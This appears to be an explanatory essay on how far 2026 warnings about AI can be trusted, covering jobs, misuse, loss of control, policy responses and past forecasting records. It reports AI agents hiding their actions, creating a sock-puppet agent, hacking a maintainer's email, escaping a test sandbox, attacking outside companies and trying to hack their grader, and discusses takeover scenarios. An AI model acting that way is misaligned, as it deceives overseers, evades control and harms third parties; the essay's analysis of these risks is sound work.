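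The second half of *Warnings* partly avoids the problem of hindsight because it applies the method to dangers that had not yet happened, including artificial intelligence, rising seas and pandemic disease. A pandemic began less than three years later, but this only slightly supports the method, since many specialists already expected another pandemic eventually and the book gave no date.

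## What are AI specialists warning of, and who has responded?

In 2017, Clarke and Eddy applied their method to several dangers, including artificial intelligence. By 2026, many of the people building AI were warning about it themselves. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He accused it and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown the same week. In November, Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI models on human ratings, told an audience in Toronto that AI systems might take over within three years.

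AI specialists warn of different harms. AI could eliminate office jobs, help criminals and hostile states carry out attacks, or escape human control, and evidence for one of these dangers is not necessarily evidence for the others.

### Office jobs

Amodei has warned since May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, or by 2030. He gave no probability. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, went further in February 2026, telling the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months. That same month, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer published a widely read essay comparing the moment to February 2020.

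Amodei expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase Quartz counted twelve times in his January 2026 essay. He means millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, working much faster than people. His best evidence comes from programming. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier models could hardly produce a sensible line of code, but now they do most of the programming at the biggest AI companies. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its own code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

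AI can do most of a task without replacing the people who used to do it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, mentions that Anthropic was still advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year in September 2026. Anthropic is growing unusually fast, so other employers may not follow its example, but its programmers are so far the clearest case of work being heavily automated without mass redundancies.

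Many AI specialists are less worried about jobs than the public is. The Pew Research Center surveyed both groups in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and found that 39% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 64% of the public.

### Cyberattacks and other misuse

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Defenders can use such a model to find and repair flaws, but attackers can use one to break in first. By the autumn, British and American security agencies were reporting more attacks by people using AI, so specialists now disagree mainly about how much worse the attacks will get. Amodei also fears that people will use AI to make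 biological weapons. His warning includes no probability or date, so it is hard to compare with the others.

The main argument over misuse concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison (2026) describes an open letter from that summer whose signatories defended such models as part of a long tradition of learning from and improving existing technology. Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, though he denied that Anthropic had ever called for a ban on open weights. Developers cannot take back a model once they have released its weights, so waiting for evidence is more useful here than in most decisions about AI. But keeping models closed leaves a few companies in control of them.

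### Loss of human control

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, named after the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, in Toronto. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would be pursuing goals and making the decisions that humans make today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

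The danger begins in training, where developers reward a model for producing answers that score well. This is different from giving it their goals, so a model can learn to get a high score by cheating. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts Christiano's example from a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, posted malicious code on a public site to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in its way, the agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user to support its request, and hacked the maintainer's email.

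Christiano put the risk of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, in an interview for Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. These estimates are consistent, because a constant risk of about 21% a year would give 50% over three years, and Christiano thinks much of the danger lies beyond the first year. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if nobody slows down.

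Such figures are judgments, since there are no past AI takeovers to check them against. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano was struck by the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Those results are strong evidence that the models are becoming more capable, but they provide little evidence about whether the models would try to seize power.

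Two developments convinced Amodei. The first, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. A group of its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

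Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no probability. His scenario assumes that models become much more capable but still behave as badly as the ones that escaped, so it becomes less likely if developers learn to train them better in the meantime.

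Coxon, who had no single discovery to report, says in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* that he left because "it's obvious that things are speeding up" and because they are not under control.

The July letter was much milder. Its signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison gives a later count of 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs a rival company. OpenAI's statement of support, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future". People who thought a takeover very unlikely could sign such a letter, so signing it doesn't show that they share Christiano's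 estimate.

### Specialists who expect it later, or not at all

The researcher Ege Erdil also thinks AI will eventually do all human work, but expects it to take longer. In a November debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. In a 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that research needs experiments and computing power as well as reasoning, so adding millions of AI researchers would speed it up less than their number suggests.

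Erdil's 20% is the chance that such AI arrives, so the chance of a disaster would be smaller. Someone who accepted that figure and gave an intelligence explosion a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe would put the risk before 2029 at 2%. That is far below Christiano's estimate but still high for so large a loss.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree more deeply. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. They wrote before the escapes of 2026, which showed that companies had not applied these methods well but left open whether the methods could work.

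Other specialists find Amodei too optimistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he opposes a pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risks that small would require many years of slowdown. Because the United States' lead over China is nowhere near that long, the group wants to stop AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

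The table lists the most specific forecasts. Only Christiano and Erdil gave probabilities, so only theirs can count towards a record of calibration.

| Forecaster | Event | Probability | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman | AI automates most office tasks | Not given | August 2027 |
| Amodei | Half of entry-level office jobs disappear | Not given ("could") | 2030 |
| Amodei | A swarm of agents is capable of taking over the internet | Not given ("could") | March to September 2027 |
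| Christiano | AI takeover | About 10% | November 2027 |
| Christiano | AI takeover, if development goes as fast as possible | About 50% | November 2029 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence, if nobody slows down | About 33% | November 2027 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% | End of 2028 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 50% | 2040 |

### Is the public unaware?

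Polls suggest that many people already worry about AI, though those who compare AI with early 2020 often suggest that most of the public has no idea what is coming. An AP-NORC poll report from October 2026 is titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views within two days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although one person can account for several views and many last only a second.

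In Pew's comparison, 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15% of the experts. 17% of the public expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 56% of the experts. Specialists were alarmed about COVID-19 and the ozone layer before most other people were, but in 2024 the public was already more worried about AI than the average specialist. Pew's experts had presented work at AI conferences, but few specialised in catastrophic risks, and some may have changed their minds since.

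People can worry about AI without knowing much about it. Pew found that 79% of experts thought Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of the public thought they did so themselves. A bad experience with a chatbot may lead someone to tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, even if they haven't heard that OpenAI's agents broke into other companies. That person may want the government to act on AI but have no opinion on whether it should restrict the training of new models.

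Even well-informed people can pay little attention to a danger they have read about. Wells, a Canadian political journalist, had been "distractedly reading" about the risks for some time, but only the lectures made them feel real and urgent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that people more senior than Coxon had given the same warning at least four times since 2023. Its reach and the political situation had changed. The information was already public, so the larger failures were in the conclusions people drew from it and what governments decided to do.

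### What companies have done

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some tests after the escapes in the summer while they added monitoring and other safeguards (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has since begun admitting "embedded evaluators", outside specialists with nearly the same access as employees. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data.

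StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's reasons for the pause: to improve the model's alignment (how well its goals match what people intend) and to protect it from theft. He considers six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the AI Futures Project's model, however, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both assessments can be right, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead in six weeks while its smaller experiments continue and its competitors keep training their models.

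AI companies face the same competitive pressure that private financiers described to Raghuram Rajan in 2005. As a narrower first step, Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He thinks this would take at least several months. Otherwise, he argues, a company that slowed down for safety could lose its methods to an adversary that did not. He admits that few people share this view.

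OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed Amodei's call for a slowdown (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). He also postponed OpenAI's public share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before its models hacked other organisations, and that executives dismissed them. If the report is accurate, OpenAI had its own warning-response gap, even though its executives knew more about the technology than government ministers did.

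### What governments have done

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the whole system. The accord created no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

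Other parts of the US government have used existing powers. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The United States and China have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

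China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This weakens the common argument that China would never agree to limits, though an essay does not commit the government to any action.

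Wider agreements have been vague. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree on a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. By that deadline, the period in which Amodei fears a swarm could seize the internet and the year to which Christiano attached a 10% risk will both have passed.

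### Do the warners have something to gain?

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. Strict rules may protect established companies, which can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than new competitors can. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same suspicion. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks also suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

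Some people who want much stricter regulation than Sacks does are suspicious too. Noah (2026) argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that Trump is foolish to reject regulation but that nobody should leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he was not worried enough to delay selling its shares to the public.

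Warnings can also serve as marketing, because calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. In a leaked prospectus for investors, Anthropic set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence that the warning was a sales tactic, because US law requires companies selling shares to disclose serious risks. Investors also have reason to dislike a warning that could bring lawsuits and new restrictions.

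The marketing theory fits Coxon badly. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and said, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Sacks's suggestion would need evidence that somebody compensated Coxon for this loss. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but wants OpenAI to halt some of its most valuable research. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the risks. People who give up money or influence to issue a warning are probably sincere, though they can still be wrong.

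Motive also matters more for judging a proposed remedy than for judging the danger. DuPont could expect to profit from selling replacements for CFCs, but the ozone layer was still thinning. If Anthropic would benefit from a law, legislators should examine that law closely, but the benefit does not affect whether OpenAI's agents escaped. The sceptics have interests too. Sacks has spent his career investing in technology companies, and Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work.

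Karpf's most useful criticism is that the embedded evaluators might not be independent of Anthropic. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but banks accept those supervisors because the government requires it. An evaluator whom Anthropic pays and can dismiss might hesitate to offend it, and one who earns a fifth as much as the staff nearby might hope to join them. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had approved its books. Amodei has since proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law, along with a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The speed limit would restrain Anthropic, which Karpf considers the current leader, but it could also make it harder for others to catch up.

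## How accurate have past predictions about AI been?

AI specialists' past predictions are better evidence of whether their warnings are correct than what they gain from giving them. Enough time has passed to check many of these predictions, though not yet those of catastrophe. Most forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, but predictions of how soon it would replace workers have tended to be too early.

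### The 2022 tournament

The best test began in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers chose the participants in advance, so nobody could pick out the successful ones afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

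The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened on four questions about AI.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
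| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Specialists and superforecasters both expected slower progress, but the specialists gave the actual outcomes about two and a half times as much probability. All four results depended on the same improvement in language models, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. Superforecasters had also underestimated the spread of COVID-19 in early 2020.

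Over all 38 questions, the specialists were about as accurate as the superforecasters. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the specialists more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. People who work on a technology may simply tend to expect it to advance quickly, which would explain why the specialists did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on hydrogen.

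Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that extended past trends. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which suits such a formula, but the result is still a reason to take a steady trend seriously even when its consequences sound absurd.

### Surveys of researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2061. That date barely changed in a second survey in 2022, which put it at 2060, but it moved to 2047 in a third survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. The researchers surveyed in 2016 also expected AI to take until about 2050 to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for American undergraduates. By 2026 AI systems were solving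 problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve.

The dates themselves are not very reliable because they depend heavily on how the question is worded. Respondents to the 2023 survey predicted that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but that AI would not be able to automate every occupation until 2116, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. This 69-year gap is far larger than the change in the predicted date between surveys.

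The Forecasting Research Institute now repeatedly surveys the same panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which makes it easier to track how their views change. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that the experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about the speed.

One of the panel's early results was wrong. The institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a forum post, pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain of moderate progress, but expected a quarter of the panel to misjudge it as rapid, would have answered 25%. The institute revised its report.

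In 2026 the panel updated its forecasts for human-level AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the next round, in which the panel was asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people. Researchers will be able to score the panel's short-term forecasts of AI's abilities long before they can score its forecast of such a catastrophe.

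### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo has published some of the most detailed predictions about AI. In August 2021, when he worked for a small research organisation, he wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a story describing each year up to 2026. He told readers that he fully expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from it (Kokotajlo, 2021).

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like* diverged from reality less than he expected. It has hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots, and AI agents that browse the web and work on their own for long periods. It also has companies losing interest in larger models and instead letting models "run longer" before they answer, a technique that became standard in 2024 and 2025. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had taken the technology of the time, asked what the obvious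 next step was, and been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

His biggest mistake was expecting AI propaganda to divide the internet into separate worlds for different ideological groups, which did not happen. He also thought that new factories would end the shortage of AI chips in 2024, but it got worse.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades Kokotajlo's 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Nineteen were right, nine were partly right or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. The share that were fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so another person might grade several predictions differently. The grader had the impression that technical predictions did better than those about society, and that Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated what AI would be able to do.

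A forecaster who becomes known for one success may just have been lucky, as the economists who made extreme forecasts in the *Wall Street Journal* often were. The next forecast is a fairer test, because nobody can select it with hindsight. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, which describes month by month how AI might take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. In one of its two endings, AI kills most of humanity in 2030. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year for such AI, but each thought it more likely than not to come later.

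*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 were on schedule but that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75%. They had expected the best score on a test of repairing software to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo had a motive to be generous because they were grading their own forecast, but the grade was unflattering, and they also disclosed an error in one of their original graphs.

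At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. That is a modest error for a forecast that critics called science fiction and that Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, compared to a Michael Crichton thriller.

In November 2026 the same group announced that events might be five months ahead of the scenario. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current increase in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out what this implied. The increase is 0.9 times the old speed, so AI's share of it makes progress

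1 + (0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 1.7

times as fast as it would otherwise be. *AI 2027* has AI providing that much help five months later.

The result surprised them, because less than three months earlier even the version of their model with the fastest progress had put its probability below 4%. The result is also uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old speed, depending on its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. If AI accounts for the same 80% share of the increase, it would be multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.1 to 2.5. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence. If METR is right, "five months ahead" describes one measure at one company, and it does not overturn the earlier finding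 that progress on most other measures was behind schedule.

The group's dates have also moved a lot. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August he gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. By November all the forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Forecasters should revise their dates when evidence arrives, but changes of a year within a few months show that the dates are not precise.

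### Predictions about jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI became good at finding many kinds of abnormality in scans, but radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, combine the images with the rest of the patient's history and discuss the results with other doctors. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. That year Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

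That describes Hinton's forecast fairly, but it is a weak defence of his advice to stop training radiologists. An American radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped training them in 2016, patients would have been waiting longer for scan results from about 2021, with no machine able to do the whole job. Medical schools were right to ignore Hinton, even though he was one of the world's leading AI researchers, because he knew much more about neural networks than about hospitals.

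It is too early to judge Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. The early end of his range, one year, passed in May 2026 with most of those jobs still in place, but the late end is 2030. Because he said "could" and gave no probability, he could claim he was not wrong even if the jobs remain in 2030.

In March 2025 he made the more precise prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fifteen months later, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code at Anthropic, a company with strong reasons to use it heavily. His prediction was too early, but much closer than that of the many programmers who had thought it ridiculous. Anthropic kept hiring, however, so his near-accuracy about code does not show that he was right about jobs.

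### Bregman's two groups

In *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026), the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman asks readers to imagine two groups of experts, one that sounds reasonable but has been wrong about AI for over a decade, and another that sounds insane but has been right. He places people who call AI a hoax or a bubble in the first group, and people who fear a catastrophe in the second. Bregman used to agree with the sceptics, but now thinks people should believe the group with the better record.

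His main example of a sceptic who was wrong is Ed Zitron, a widely read critic of the AI industry. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found all but one wrong. In November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue rose by 22% the next year. He also wrote that Google's chief executive should lose his job for aiming to reach 500 million users with its Gemini chatbot, which later reached 750 million.

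In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu finds that one of Zitron's 26 predictions was correct. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions, without favouring right or wrong ones, and then read the original posts. Luu dropped predictions that nobody could test or that were almost bound to come true, such as a claim that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. Luu thinks the review almost certainly contains mistakes, but a handful of them would not make the record a good one. Some of the predictions were about company finances, though, and have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

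### Who belongs in each group?

Other sceptics have predicted better than Zitron, particularly when they made narrower claims. In early 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry, predicted that no model that year would be a huge advance on GPT-4, that several companies would catch up with it, and that prices would fall sharply. He was mostly right. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI to change society over decades, and the evidence on jobs so far fits that view better than it fits the early end of Amodei's range.

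Some of the believers have very poor records. Luu found in *Futurist predictions* that only 7% of the predictions he checked by Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of exponential progress, had come true. In 2001, Kurzweil expected people to have unlimited lifespans by 2011. Kokotajlo told Collier that Amodei and several others at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected human-level AI to exist by now. Counting Kokotajlo but not Kurzweil when judging the believers' accuracy would mean choosing forecasters by their results.

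It would have been hard to know in advance which predictions about AI to believe. Modern AI surprised Scott Aaronson, who had also been slow to see the danger of COVID-19. In *On being wrong about AI*, he says that even in hindsight he knows of no principle that should have led him to predict it. The few people who did predict it, such as Kurzweil, gave dates so precise that they seemed to have no sound method.

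Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, makes a more careful case than Bregman's. In 2015 he went to a conference where many people were worried about AI, and wrote an article arguing that they were wasting their time. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) calls that argument obviously wrong. Some of the people he criticized went on to do important work on AI, and two forecasters from the same circles predicted the events of 2025 very accurately, though they underestimated AI companies' revenue. Matthews had met these people before anyone knew who was right, which makes hindsight less of a problem. But he does not remember everyone he spoke to, and the three he names from those conversations all became prominent. He also works for a foundation that pays for research on AI risk.

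The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, has a more mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds three of the essay's main predictions on track, two still open and two too early to grade. It finds one clearly wrong, the prediction that freely available models would fall far behind.

The 2022 tournament best addresses the problem of selection, and it supports a weaker version of Bregman's claim. The specialists were more worried about AI than the superforecasters and also predicted its progress more accurately. But on average they gave the actual outcomes only about a one in four chance, so their record falls far short of being right again and again.

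### From capability to catastrophe

Even if all past predictions about AI capabilities had been right, that would not prove that AI will kill anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 short-term questions with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100, and found correlations that were all close to zero. Few of those questions were about AI, so the test could have missed a weak link, but the results don't suggest that the more accurate forecasters were either more or less worried about catastrophe.

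Debate has not settled the matter either. In the tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, hardly changed either group's views. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were very worried about AI and eleven who were not, and the two groups still disagreed widely afterwards.

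Predicting a catastrophe takes different knowledge from predicting a test score, which Kokotajlo could do by extending a trend. The catastrophe in *AI 2027* requires AI to surpass people, acquire goals its makers did not intend, hide them, escape every attempt to stop it and then choose to kill. Kokotajlo agrees that each layer of speculation makes a story less likely. If each of those five steps had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, all five would have a 33% chance of happening (0.8⁵).

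A third would still be an enormous risk, more than enough to justify most precautions. Anyone who thought the danger was small because AI would not become powerful soon should raise their estimate, because the record on capability has removed their main reason. Someone who expects powerful AI to remain controllable has much less reason to raise theirs, because faster progress on mathematics and programming is not direct evidence about control.

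### Direction and timing

Hinton was partly right about radiology but wrong about the timing. Amodei expected progress in code too soon, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in at least its first year. The tournament's forecasters and the surveyed researchers expected progress later than it came. Forecasters have therefore predicted the direction of AI progress better than its timing, much like the economists who foresaw the 2008 crisis but misjudged its timing by up to several years.

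Bregman relies on the dates more than this record justifies. He writes that 2027 may be the wildest year in human history, and presents the five-month lead as a fact, without mentioning METR's doubts or the slower progress on other measures. Governments have time to pass laws and train inspectors if the scenario is right but two years early, but only months if it is right and on time. A sensible government would prepare for the early date where that takes little money or effort, and avoid commitments that make sense only if the date is correct. Closing radiology training would have been such a commitment.

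Bregman's practical advice is milder than his title. According to Foster's *Do we really need to panic about AI?* (2026), he asks people to call their representatives, protest, donate to AI safety organisations and talk to others about the danger. Foster finds it "ludicrous" to answer the threat of armageddon with a phone call to a senator. It would be ludicrous if armageddon were certain, but the size and date of the danger are unknown, and a call that takes a few minutes is easily worth making.

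## Is AI change likely to arrive as a sudden shock?

Specialists disagree about both when AI will become powerful and how quickly it would then change everything else. Some expect a sudden shock, because AI's abilities are growing exponentially and AI has begun to speed up its own development. Others expect decades of gradual change, because hospitals, factories and governments are slow to adopt anything new. Both sides accept that AI is improving fast. They differ over whether its effects must wait for institutions to adopt it, and the answer depends on the kind of harm.

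### Time horizons

The best-known evidence for rapid change is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR's researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

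p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b were 1, the agent would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. The horizon measures how hard a task is, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

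In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would increase horizons about tenfold, to 270 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks. A second year would take them to about 2,700 hours, more than most people work in a year.

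The start and end figures imply a slightly slower pace. Growing from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. At that rate, the horizon would be about 195 hours, or five working weeks, in November 2027. The two figures are not strictly comparable because METR changed its tasks between them, but at either pace an assistant that can do a few days' work would become one that can do a month's work.

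### How the trend could bend or mislead

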